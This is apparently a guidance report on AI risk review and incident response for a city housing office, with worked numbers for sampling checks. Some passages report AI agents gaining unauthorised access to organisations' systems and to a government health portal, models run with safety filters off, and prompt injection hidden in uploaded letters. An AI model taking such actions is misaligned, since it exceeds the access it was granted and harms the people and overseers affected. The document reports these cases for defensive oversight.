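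The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in processing benefit claims give a raw score of 30 and level I, based on an earlier version of the questionnaire. The mitigation score of 29 did not reduce the raw score. The department changed its workload process to put active claims first, and officers recalculate a file if the client enquires about it. The housing office's system refuses claims by itself, so the office's staff can't cite the Canadian result as evidence that benefit systems are low-risk and have to compare what the two systems do.

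### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the June 2025 amendments, sets out what follows from each level. The adopted text may differ in detail. These are the main requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside experts** | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
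| **Final decision** | The system may decide; staff check quality and can override it | As level I | A human decides | A human decides |
| **Explanation** | A general account on a public website | Also the reasons for each refusal | As level II | As level II |
| **Staff training** | General, for each role | As level I | Recurring, with technical content | As level III |
| **Approval to operate** | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | As level I | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

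At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before development begins, test the system, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The draft also added a named approver for levels I and II. The earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval at those levels, so the official responsible could have been unaware that a low-rated system was about to start.

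Peer review by outside experts begins at level II. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends experts from outside the department and expects at least five years' relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The department supplies evidence such as bias tests, model and data documentation, privacy and security assessments and, where possible, access to the model. At level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

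The reviewers first compare the team's questionnaire answers with the evidence and confirm the level. If discrepancies call for a new assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Their report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the assistant deputy minister sees both the report and the response before launch. The department then publishes the review or a plain-language summary. The reviewers can delay a weak project, and their published findings can embarrass its owners, but only the official or body that grants approval can refuse it.

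### Who reviews and who can refuse

The pilot version of Australia's assessment for government agencies starts with a threshold assessment, in which staff rate the severity of each risk. According to the Australian Government's *Internal review and next steps*, staff then list every medium or high risk in a summary table, along with every "no" answer from later parts of the form, so a single bad answer stays visible regardless of the others. They add treatments and rate the residual risk. A qualified lawyer must state in writing whether the use case and its data meet legal requirements.

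An internal governance body then reviews the whole assessment. It may accept medium risks, recommend further treatment, or recommend that the agency not go ahead. If a high residual risk remains, the agency must consider whether an external review would help, but it doesn't have to commission one. It must also consider any recommendations from outside reviewers, but it still decides whether to accept the risk and proceed. A reluctant agency therefore faces less outside pressure than it would in Canada, where expert review is compulsory from level II.

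Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and a tool directs them to the requirements that apply. The company combines this sorting with expert review, and has added quality control because the sorting can go wrong. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, about a quarter of all such submissions since 2019. Over 30% of these recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features.

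Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of what it could do, even though scheduling meetings is not a sensitive subject. The Sensitive Uses team identified the main risks with the company's red team, which deliberately tries to make systems fail. The product team then tested how well the agent resisted hidden instructions, avoided harmful output and kept to its task. The product team also required the agent to get the user's explicit approval before sending or changing content, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

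The Copilot Health review required different evidence. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians assessed the product, which answers health questions using people's own records. Microsoft first offered it to selected American adults, who resembled the people in its earlier user research. A housing office could similarly start with the types of claim that its tests covered well. Caseworkers would handle claims from people with two jobs until the office had tested the system on more of their payslips.

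The power to refuse is clearest for "restricted uses", which Microsoft doesn't allow its teams to deploy. For sensitive uses, the company describes the central team's role as oversight and guidance. Microsoft's earlier *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds "unsupported uses", foreseeable uses that the company did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. A deployer should ask its supplier for a list of unsupported uses before choosing a review level. If the supplier never tested its model on benefit decisions, the office has to do that testing itself.

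| Scheme | Who reviews | Who can refuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | The project's own team, then outside experts from level II | The official or body that must approve that level | Questionnaire, bias tests, model and data documents, privacy and security assessments |
| Australian Government | A lawyer and an internal governance body, sometimes outsiders | The agency; the governance body may recommend refusal | Written legal statement, list of risks, treatments and residual ratings |
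| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Product team and the Office of Responsible AI | Company policy bars restricted uses; the central team oversees and guides sensitive ones | Risk assessment, red-team findings and tests of the safeguards |

The housing office needs to fill in the same columns. The digital services manager shouldn't approve the claims system, because that manager chose it and is accountable for its savings. The director of housing could approve it after reading a report by someone outside the service, and the office could give written reasons for any recommendation it rejects.

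### Capability thresholds at the AI laboratories

A company that builds general models can't review every use because it doesn't know them all, so it also sets review levels by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a model gets deeper checks and stronger safeguards.

In its 2025 filing, Microsoft described three capabilities that it tracked: giving significant help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, giving significant help towards highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Models rated low or medium could be deployed with appropriate safeguards. Those rated high or critical needed further review and mitigation first. This is a worst-factor rule, so a model rated high for cyberattacks gets the deeper review even if it is no help in making weapons. Qualified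 outside experts took part in the evaluations, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. In early 2026, Microsoft updated the framework to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks built on the same idea. The 2025 versions differed mainly in who made the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, using written reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed similar reports and advised the company's leadership, which decided. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels". If a model reached one, a corporate governance body had to accept a safety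 case before the model's general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough.

In each of these arrangements, the company that wanted to release the model also had the power to approve the release. The companies can also amend the frameworks, so anyone relying on one should check the version in force.

A threshold review also can't replace the deployer's own review, because these thresholds concern catastrophic harm, and a model far below all of them can still misread a payslip. A model that has crossed a threshold doesn't automatically make every application sensitive, either. The meeting-notes tool may need only an hour of review even if it runs on the same powerful model as the claims system, provided that it has no access to other systems and nobody uses it for anything else.

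### From one review to continuous oversight

All of these methods depend on reviewers being able to understand a system by examining it before launch. That is harder with agents, which may remember earlier sessions, use new tools and pass work to other agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a move towards governing systems continuously throughout their life, with more emphasis on agents' identities, tool permissions and monitoring of their actions.

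Some of the review's conclusions become controls in the running system. If reviewers decide that an agent may read claims but not make payments, software can enforce that limit each time the agent tries to act. Staff can require human approval for sensitive or hard-to-undo actions, and can rerun the same tests after each change. Microsoft has also rewritten its internal standard so that core requirements apply to every system and extra ones apply to particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. The company can update the extra requirements as new capabilities appear, without rewriting the core.

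In the same year, Microsoft reported making its pre-release reviews more rigorous and using phased releases to gather evidence. Under the Canadian scheme, departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that it describes the system they built. After that they must review it on a schedule, and the Government of Canada suggests doing so more often for systems in levels III and IV, systems with high volumes and systems in a fast-changing environment.

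If the housing office oversaw every application continuously, it would bring back the work that review levels were meant to save. It can instead reserve daily monitoring and enforced permissions for the claims system and check the website tool once a quarter. The meeting-notes tool needs another review only if its use changes.

### Understated answers, queues and drift

The team that wants to launch a system usually answers the questions that set its review level. It knows the system best, but it also faces the extra work that a high rating brings. In Canada, a peer reviewer begins by checking the team's answers. This is a good remedy, but it leaves a large gap because peer review starts at level II, so a team that understates the risks enough to be rated level I avoids the check. Publishing the assessment helps a little if people read it, since an advice charity, for example, might spot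 a misleading answer.

Factual questions reduce the temptation to give a convenient answer. "Can it refuse someone money without a member of staff seeing the case?" is harder to fudge than "Is this application sensitive?" because it has a right answer that others can check. The factual questions that Microsoft's employees answer have this advantage. The Government of Canada recommends that a multi-disciplinary team complete its assessment, which also makes it harder for one keen manager to shade the answers.

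The city can also check a random sample of the applications that got the lightest review. Giving 15 of the 150 a 10-hour review would add 150 hours, raising the year's total from 1,350 to 1,500. If teams have understated the risk of ten of the 150, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one. Most of the ten will still go undetected, so the sample works mainly as a deterrent. Reviewers can improve the odds by adding applications that scored just below a boundary. The housing office's claims system would have been one of these if it had scored three points fewer.

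If one reviewer spent 40 hours on every application, the city would need five years to get through all 200. A team that needs a tool this month may start using it without registering it, and then nobody would check it. This is a guess about how people behave under pressure, not a measured effect, but the incentive is clear.

The remedy is to give quick answers to honest applications for harmless tools. Most applications in the lightest level should get an answer the same day, based on the questionnaire alone. The city can set a deadline for the others. If reviewers miss it, the application should go to a senior manager who can find more staff, and should not be treated as approved. Teams waiting for a full review can test with old or invented data, but they can't avoid the review by calling the launch a pilot. The Government of Canada explains that, under its rules, a pilot counts as live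 use if its outputs contribute to decisions about real people.

The city also needs to register tools that staff are already using. It could offer a period in which anyone can register one without blame, then search its existing records, such as purchases and complaints, for the rest. The Government of Canada used existing records to build the first version of its public AI register, drawing on published assessments, information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and lists of services.

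Drift is harder to notice because nobody has to break a rule or even make a decision. The housing office's transcription tool begins as a way to save typing. Then the supplier adds a summary of each call, and caseworkers start reading the summary instead of the transcript for disputed claims. Someone can now lose their rent support because a summary left out a second job. Canada's rules cover a tool that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility, so the new use would need an assessment even though the old one might not have.

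The Government of Canada tells departments to do a new assessment when a system gains better analytical capabilities, serves a different group of clients, or is used for a related or different service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to other servers don't require one. Retraining a model doesn't either, unless it significantly affects what the system can do or how it functions. The retraining exemption is risky for the housing office because a supplier may describe a harmful update as minor. The office should follow the risk register's rule and test every update, and reopen the full review only if a test fails or the use has changed.

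It also helps if the inventory states each tool's permitted use in words that staff can check. For the transcription tool, the entry might read: "Transcribes calls. Caseworkers do not use its output to decide claims." Each quarter the tool's owner asks two or three caseworkers whether that is still true. If it isn't, the office either stops the new use or gives the tool the review required for systems involved in deciding claims.

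## Writing the incident plan: roles, authority and playbooks

Even a full review will miss some faults, so the housing office also needs written instructions for when its claims system wrongly refuses people. The person who opens the plan may be a duty officer on a Friday evening, with an advice charity on the phone and the claims manager on a train. That officer must be able to find, within a minute or two, what they may do without asking anyone and whom to ring. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, an undated template for public agencies, sensibly advises keeping the plan simple.

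### What the document contains

| Part | At the housing office | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All three AI systems, including the call-transcription tool | Staff argue over whether the plan applies |
| Roles | One incident commander, who runs the response, and a deputy | Two managers give conflicting orders, or neither gives any |
| Decision authority | Who may hold refusals, stop the system and restart it | The person who notices the harm has to wait for someone else |
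| Contacts | Names, deputies and out-of-hours numbers | Nobody can reach the one person who knows what to do |
| Logs | What the model received and produced for each claim, and its version | Staff can't find everyone the fault affected |
| Playbooks | Written steps for each serious entry in the risk register | Staff improvise |
| Supplier duties | The supplier's emergency number and its obligations under the contract | The supplier replies on Monday |
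| Message templates | Letters and statements that a lawyer has already approved | Claimants wait while staff argue over wording |

The City of San José's plan covers every AI system deployed by staff, contractors or anyone acting for the agency. It also lists events that people must report to the head of the response team, such as falling accuracy, suspected bias, a broken human check or suspected harm to someone's livelihood. The head then decides whether to declare an incident. The list works well for a housing office because a caseworker can check a problem against it without judging how serious the problem is.

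The template's definition of a near miss, which it calls a "near harm", is less helpful. An event counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm and wasn't put there to do so. If the office's own test catches the payslip fault before an update goes live, the event doesn't qualify, because the test exists to catch such faults. The office would then have no record that its supplier had sent out a bad update. It should log failed tests as near misses without calling out the response team.

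The City of San José tells agencies to keep the contact list current and to hold a paper copy, in case the incident affects the systems that store it. Each role also needs deputies. If each person has a 70% chance of answering on a Friday evening, there is a 30% chance that nobody answers when the plan lists one person, and about a 3% chance (0.3³) when it lists three. The 3% figure would be higher at Christmas, when all three may be away.

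CoSAI lists twelve items to log when an AI system runs. For the claims system, the main ones are the time, a reference that links the entry to the claim, the instructions and documents the model received, its full output, and the model's version. Staff have to save the output because a rerun may not reproduce it. They can use the version number to check whether the wrong refusals began with an update, and then search for everyone that version refused. CoSAI also recommends deciding during system design how long to keep logs. If the supplier deletes them after 30 days and a tenant appeals after 60, the office can't show what happened.

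Someone also has to write down what people did. The *AI Incident Response Plan Form* from Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) has separate boxes for when an incident occurred and when someone discovered it. Other boxes cover the system's vendor and version, the notifications, a timeline, and why existing controls didn't prevent the incident. The housing office should add a box for who decided to act and when. Otherwise, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether staff were slow to notice the problem or slow to decide.

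### Who decides and who does the work

Organisations often set out roles in a RACI matrix, named after the initials of four kinds of involvement. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person has final authority over it and answers for the result. Consulted people give advice, and informed people only hear what is happening. CoSAI gives this example and tells organisations to adapt it:

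| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
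| Post-incident report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The commander decides whether to take a model offline, and the engineer carries out the decision. The commander has to weigh the harm to claimants against the effects of stopping the service, but doesn't need to know which setting to change. Every row has exactly one accountable role, so two managers can't each assume that the decision belongs to the other.

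In the table, legal staff are "consulted" before the model goes offline, and a nervous commander could take this to mean waiting for a lawyer to call back before doing anything. The housing office's plan should state that the commander may stop the system first and consult afterwards. The commander is also accountable for the incident report, including any account of the commander's own mistakes, so someone outside the service should write or at least check it.

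The matrix also has a column for an in-house AI engineer. The housing office doesn't have one, so it has to divide that column between a member of the digital services team, who changes the settings, and the supplier's engineers, who investigate the model. The office also needs columns for the supplier and for the claims manager, who has to find caseworkers when the system stops. The duty officer acts as commander until the claims manager takes over.

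### What the duty officer may do alone

The City of San José authorises its response team to take whatever steps it considers necessary to contain an incident. This broad power belongs to the team, but only one person may be on duty on a Friday evening. The city's template also puts pausing the affected systems under "eradication and recovery", in the same sentence as finding the root cause, so a reader in a hurry could conclude that the investigation comes before the pause.

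A pre-authorised action, which a named person may take without asking for approval, avoids both problems. In the earlier example of the faulty update, wrong refusals rose from 180 to 270 between the charity's call and the move to caseworkers. If the duty officer had been able to start that move at once, and it had taken the same half day, the total would have stopped at 210.

The less staff time an action takes and the easier it is to reverse, the more junior the person who may take it alone. Suppose the claims system normally refuses 300 claims a day and the faulty update adds 60 more. If the duty officer holds all 360 refusals for a caseworker to check, at five minutes each, the checks take 30 hours a day, enough work for four caseworkers. Stopping the system completely would require 22 caseworkers. The duty officer may therefore hold refusals alone, while the claims manager or a deputy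 decides on a full stop.

Managers may worry that a one-day hold for a false alarm takes 25 hours of checking and delays 300 correct refusals. If four alarms in five are false, five one-day holds take 130 hours and prevent about 60 wrong refusals, assuming the caseworkers catch them all. That is about two hours of work for each household that would otherwise have lost its rent support, which seems worthwhile.

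Restarting is different because waiting another day usually does less harm than restarting a system that is still faulty, so the office can reserve that decision for the director of housing.

### A playbook for wrongful refusals

CoSAI recommends separate playbooks for problems such as bias, drift and data leakage. When the charity first rings, however, nobody knows whether the cause is an update, a new payslip layout or something else. The office should name each playbook after what staff can see at the start. This one uses CoSAI's six parts, with example thresholds and time limits:

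1. **Incident type.** The system refuses valid claims from people who have something in common, such as two jobs or the same employer. Staff use this playbook whatever the cause.
2. **Detection.** Caseworkers overturn five refusals with a shared feature in one week, the charity reports a pattern, or the supplier warns of a fault. Anyone may ring the duty phone.
3. **Triage and severity.** The duty officer searches the log for similar refusals since the last update and sets a severity level, the grade that decides whom to call and how fast. This takes no more than 15 minutes. The duty officer then rings the claims manager, the digital services manager and the supplier.
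4. **Containment steps.** The duty officer holds every refusal until a caseworker has checked it and writes down the time. Digital services copies the logs. Nobody changes the model or its settings until the copy is complete.
5. **Eradication and recovery procedures.** The supplier restores the last version that passed the office's tests. Digital services tests it on the wrongly refused claims as well as the usual 1,000 past ones. Caseworkers recheck every refusal with the shared feature, including those that nobody complained about. The director of housing approves the restart.
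6. **Communication plan.** The claims manager sends each affected claimant the approved letter, with a payment date and a direct telephone number. The press office uses the approved statement, and the duty officer rings the charity back the same day.

The plan limits triage to 15 minutes because CoSAI's structure puts triage before containment, and without a limit a conscientious duty officer might spend the evening counting refusals while the system makes more. CoSAI also advises making forensic copies before containment, which makes sense when containment could destroy evidence. Holding refusals doesn't alter the model or its logs, so the office can do that before making the copies. It has to make them before restoring an earlier version, because that might erase evidence.

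The office needs a playbook for each serious entry in the risk register and a short general one for events that fit none of them. The general playbook can be four lines long: hold refusals, copy the logs, ring the claims manager, ring the supplier.

### Four published guides

An office that doesn't want to start from a blank page can borrow from several guides, but their authors had different readers in mind.

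The City of San José's template is the easiest for a public agency to fill in. It has five phases, from preparation to post-incident activity, with blanks for job titles and email addresses. It also lists what to keep in a "jump bag" for responders, including an empty notebook in case the computers fail. CoSAI's framework is much longer and more technical. It is strongest on roles, playbooks and logs, though the office would have to write its own playbooks for ordinary failures.

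The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), sets out ideas and leaves detailed procedures to later publications. Its *Summary Edition* (2026) describes itself as a prompt for further work, not a list of best practices. Both editions rate a system on observability (how well staff can see what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (how well they can stop or change it).

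The housing office can switch off its system but can't see why the model misread a payslip. Japan AISI calls this "limited observation" and warns that it leads to overly broad shutdowns. The office can reduce that risk with better logs and narrower switches, such as one that holds back only refusals.

NIST, NSA and CISA organise their ten practices into five stages:

- **Prepare:** design technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
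- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, a report for the security news site ISSSource, notes a particular focus on models that developers have not yet deployed and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They would help the housing office if its agent started booking repairs without instruction, but they don't cover the payslip fault, where the system does its assigned task badly. They ask organisations to set their own severity scores and list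 severity scoring among the areas for future work.

| Guide | Main structure | Intended readers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of San José | Five phases, reporting triggers, three response levels | Public agencies | Role matrix, playbooks for particular incidents, supplier duties |
| CoSAI | Role matrix, six-part playbooks, logs, response workflow | Security leaders, engineers, responders, policymakers, project leads | Sample playbooks for failures without an attacker; a supplier column in the matrix |
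| Japan AISI | Observability and controllability | Senior managers, security teams, policymakers, smaller organisations | Detailed procedures; most of preparation and post-incident work |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Ten practices in five stages | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Ordinary errors in assigned tasks; a common severity scale |

The housing office could start from San José's template and add CoSAI's matrix and playbook structure. It should write the supplier's duties itself, because all four guides leave most of that work to the deployer.

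### Dividing the work with the supplier

CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's basic robustness, safety training, secure hosting and standard safeguards. The customer manages the instructions and data it gives the model, filters the results, monitors compliance and detects incidents. The office would therefore have to detect the payslip fault, even though the fault would begin in the supplier's update, where the office can't see it.

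An invented case from Japan AISI shows how missing records can prevent companies from finding the cause of an incident. One company develops a model, a second trains it further on data from several sources, and a third uses it to support business decisions. Some of the added data is mislabeled, and as a result the third company gives a business partner incorrect instructions. The developer says its base model has no issues. The second company hasn't kept the training logs, so nobody can establish the cause, and the customer suspends its use of AI. In a better version of the case, the second company has recorded where its data came from, so the companies can find the bad labels and restore the model to a safe state.

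The housing office had to ask for logs in the contract, because after the incident it couldn't recover logs that nobody had kept. If it buys through an intermediary, it also needs to know that the intermediary has obtained matching promises from the developer.

Official guidance has not settled who should do what, and a deployer signing a contract this winter can't wait until it does. In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants and, according to NIST's agenda, a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents. NIST's planned further work includes clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, along with evidence collection and the sharing of incident information.

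*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements in AI security. Response frameworks and playbooks suited to AI supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The group was small, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the ranking fits the housing office's position, since writing a few duties into a contract costs little compared with a week of manual claims.

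The time limits below are examples, and a small city may not get all of them:

| Matter | What the office can do | What the supplier can do | What the contract should promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of each claim | Keep the documents and decisions, and save the model's outputs | Keep its own logs of requests | The supplier keeps logs until the appeal period ends and provides them within one working day |
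| Model versions | See only what the supplier discloses | Keep the full update history | Every decision carries a version number, and the office gets ten working days' notice of updates |
| Stopping | Hold refusals or stop sending claims | Withdraw the model from customers | The supplier warns the office before withdrawing the model, except in an emergency |
| Going back to an earlier version | Ask for it | Restore it | The previous version stays available for 30 days after an update |
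| Finding the cause | Rerun past claims and compare results | Examine the model and its training | An engineer starts within four hours and reports the findings in writing |
| Faults at other customers | Learn of them by chance | See them first | The supplier tells the office the same day |

The contract can require the supplier to report in writing what it tested, on which version, and with what result, because it is too easy to say by telephone that the model is normal. The office should send the supplier examples of the wrong decisions, with personal details removed where possible, and say when the fault seems to have started. The supplier needs a channel for receiving such reports, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers create.

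If the supplier refuses to keep old versions available, the office must take rollback out of its playbook and arrange for more trained caseworkers. It should do so before launch, because a playbook step that depends on the supplier's goodwill may fail when several customers need help at once.

Legal responsibility may also fall on the deployer. Japan AISI discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which countries may adopt or ignore. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. If the housing office's agent booked repair visits by mistake, a contractor might therefore try to hold the office to the bookings.

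The model law gives the system's user some protection when the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect the action. But Japan AISI worries that people may say the user should have expected almost anything, because AI is known to be unpredictable. The office can reduce this risk by agreeing with its contractors that only a booking from a staff member counts. The city's lawyers would have to check how local law treats other cases.

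### A separate plan or an annex

The office could write all of this as a separate AI plan or as an annex to the city's security plan. The best argument for a separate plan is that a security team may have little to contribute. Most incidents in the analysis Brennen reports involved no attacker, and a claims manager knows more than a security analyst about how to correct a wrongful refusal. A security plan may also be confidential, so the duty officer might not have a copy. Raunak and Cihon describe a similar split at NIST, which has separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction.

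Having two plans causes trouble when an incident falls under both. If a claimant hides instructions in an uploaded letter and the system wrongly pays out money, the security manager and the claims manager could each take command, or each wait for the other. The City of San José's template is a separate plan, and staff using it are meant to contact the head of the AI team, the chief information security officer and the legal office in unclear cases. That brings the right people together but doesn't settle who is in charge.

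Japan AISI and the three US agencies build on existing security practice. An annex is the better choice for the housing office too, as long as people outside the security team can read and use it without opening the main plan. The annex can share the security plan's on-call rota, contact list and incident record, but have its own triggers and playbooks.

The annex also needs a rule for who commands in mixed incidents. The duty officer commands until the claims manager takes over. If an attacker still has access to the city's systems, the security manager takes over instead, and the claims manager keeps working on the claims. A model developer, or a city with an AI team on call day and night, may have good reason to keep a separate plan, but it would need the same rule in both documents.

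## Detecting an incident and judging how serious it is

The playbook for wrongful refusals begins when somebody rings the duty phone. In the example of the faulty update, nobody rang for three days, and by then the system had wrongly refused 180 people. The office can shorten that delay by looking for problems in more places and deciding in advance how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm.

### Where warnings come from

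CoSAI recommends automated monitoring of performance, safety, fairness and security, along with channels for staff, users and suppliers to report problems. The housing office should also take reports from outsiders, such as the advice charity, and have caseworkers recheck a random sample of decisions.

| Source | Good at noticing | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | Sudden changes in the numbers staff chose to track | Wrong decisions that leave those numbers unchanged |
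| Sampled human checks | Errors of any kind, including ones nobody predicted | Rare faults, and mistakes the checkers make too |
| User complaints | Harm that people feel | People who give up, and payments made in error |
| Staff reports | Oddities that no measurement covers | Claims that no member of staff reads |
| Suppliers | Faults that other customers have already met | Faults peculiar to the office's own claimants |
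| Outsiders | Patterns across many people, and misuse that insiders hide | Anything that never reaches them |

The simplest automated check counts refusals, which the faulty update raises from 300 a day to 360. If the count varied only by chance, it would stay between about 270 and 330 on 19 days out of 20, and 360 would stand out on the first evening. Real counts also vary with the time of month, so 360 may look like an ordinary busy day. And if a fault makes the system refuse 60 valid claims and approve 60 invalid ones, the total doesn't change. A separate count for people with two jobs would be far more sensitive, since their refusals might jump from 20 a day to 80. Staff can only set up such counts for groups they have thought of, so they should take the list of groups from the risk register.

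Automated searches also miss incidents in records they don't cover. In July 2026, the model developer Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the set in August, while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first pass picked out. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

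Somebody also has to read what the monitoring collects. US Rep. Casar's office, in a letter to Anthropic about these incidents, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The housing office should be able to name the person who reviews its logs.

Complaints arrive late because a claimant has to receive the letter, suspect a mistake and find time to object. The office can then miss a pattern if it handles each complaint separately. If 12 of Monday's 60 wrongly refused claimants ask for a recheck and six caseworkers take two each, all 12 may get their money without anyone suspecting a common fault. Caseworkers should enter the reason for every overturned refusal in one shared list. They should also record their own suspicions there, although they will see fewer files, and so notice less, if the system decides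 claims by itself.

Suppliers may learn of an incident first but wait until they are sure before reporting it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A similar delay by the housing office's supplier would leave the office running a faulty system for a month. The office should ask its supplier for early warnings, even uncertain ones, and give it the duty number, because a general inbox may go unread over a weekend.

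Outsiders sometimes notice incidents that internal checks have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a tip in April 2026 that led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who were using its models for work outside their assignments. They had been able to do so for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so almost all of the delay was in detecting it.

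### How many claims to check

Random checks have the advantage that the office can calculate how quickly they are likely to reveal a fault. Suppose caseworkers recheck a random 100 of the day's 2,000 claims and raise an alarm if they find five or more errors. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors among *n* claims is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from *n*. At the usual error rate of 1%, the chances of finding zero, one, two, three or four errors are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5%, 6.1% and 1.5%. These add up to 99.7%, so a false alarm happens on about 0.3% of days, or a little less than once in a working year.

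If a bad update raises the error rate to 4%, the chance of five or more errors on any given day is about 37%. An alarm then takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7 days, during which the system wrongly refuses about 160 extra people. There is a 10% chance that five working days pass without an alarm.

A larger sample or a different threshold changes these figures:

| Claims checked a day | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarms in 250 days | Daily chance of an alarm at 4% | Average days to alarm | Extra wrong refusals by then |
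|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.4 | 14% | 7.2 | 430 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.6 | 57% | 1.8 | 110 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 37% | 2.7 | 160 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.1 | 21% | 4.7 | 280 |
| 200 | 7 | 1.1 | 69% | 1.4 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from five errors to four saves about a day per fault but adds about four false alarms a year. Doubling the sample saves slightly more time with hardly any extra false alarms, but 100 checks at five minutes each already take more than eight hours, so the office would need a second full-time checker.

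The office can do better by checking mostly refusals. Suppose half of the usual 20 daily errors are wrong refusals. Then 10 of the 300 ordinary refusals are wrong, about 3%, and the faulty update raises this to 70 out of 360, about 19%. If caseworkers check 70 refusals and 30 approvals, and raise an alarm at eight wrong refusals, they have about a 97% chance of catching the fault on the first day, with false alarms on only about 0.2% of days. They check the 30 approvals to look for money paid out wrongly.

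All of this assumes the checkers recognise every error. If they see the system's answer first and notice only 70% of its mistakes, the average wait under the original rule rises from 2.7 days to 6.7. Caseworkers should therefore decide each sampled claim before they see the system's decision.

Small faults take much longer to find. If the error rate only doubles, to 2%, the original rule raises an alarm on about 5% of days, so the average wait is about 20 working days, during which almost 400 extra errors occur. A weekly count cuts the average wait to about 12 working days. An alarm set at 11 or more errors in 500 checks would go off in about 42% of weeks at the doubled rate and in about 1% of normal weeks.

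### Triage

Triage is the quick assessment that turns a warning into a decision about who must act and how fast. CoSAI bases it on severity, the effect on customers, exposure to regulators and "blast radius", meaning how far the harm could spread. The housing office's duty officer has 15 minutes for it. When the charity rings on Thursday morning, the officer works through four steps:

1. **Confirm.** The officer opens three of the charity's cases and compares the payslips with the system's output. Two plain mistakes are enough.
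2. **Scope.** A search of the log finds 240 refusals of people with two jobs since Monday's update, when 60 would be normal. About 180 are probably wrong, and the number is still growing.
3. **Grade.** The officer sets the severity level, using the worst figure that the evidence doesn't rule out. Here that is 240 people.
4. **Escalate.** The officer rings the people listed for that level and tells them how many claimants are affected, since when, and what nobody knows yet.

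If the 15 minutes run out, the officer grades the incident on what is known so far. A manager can lower the grade later with little harm, but a grade that is too low leaves people unprotected while staff look for more evidence.

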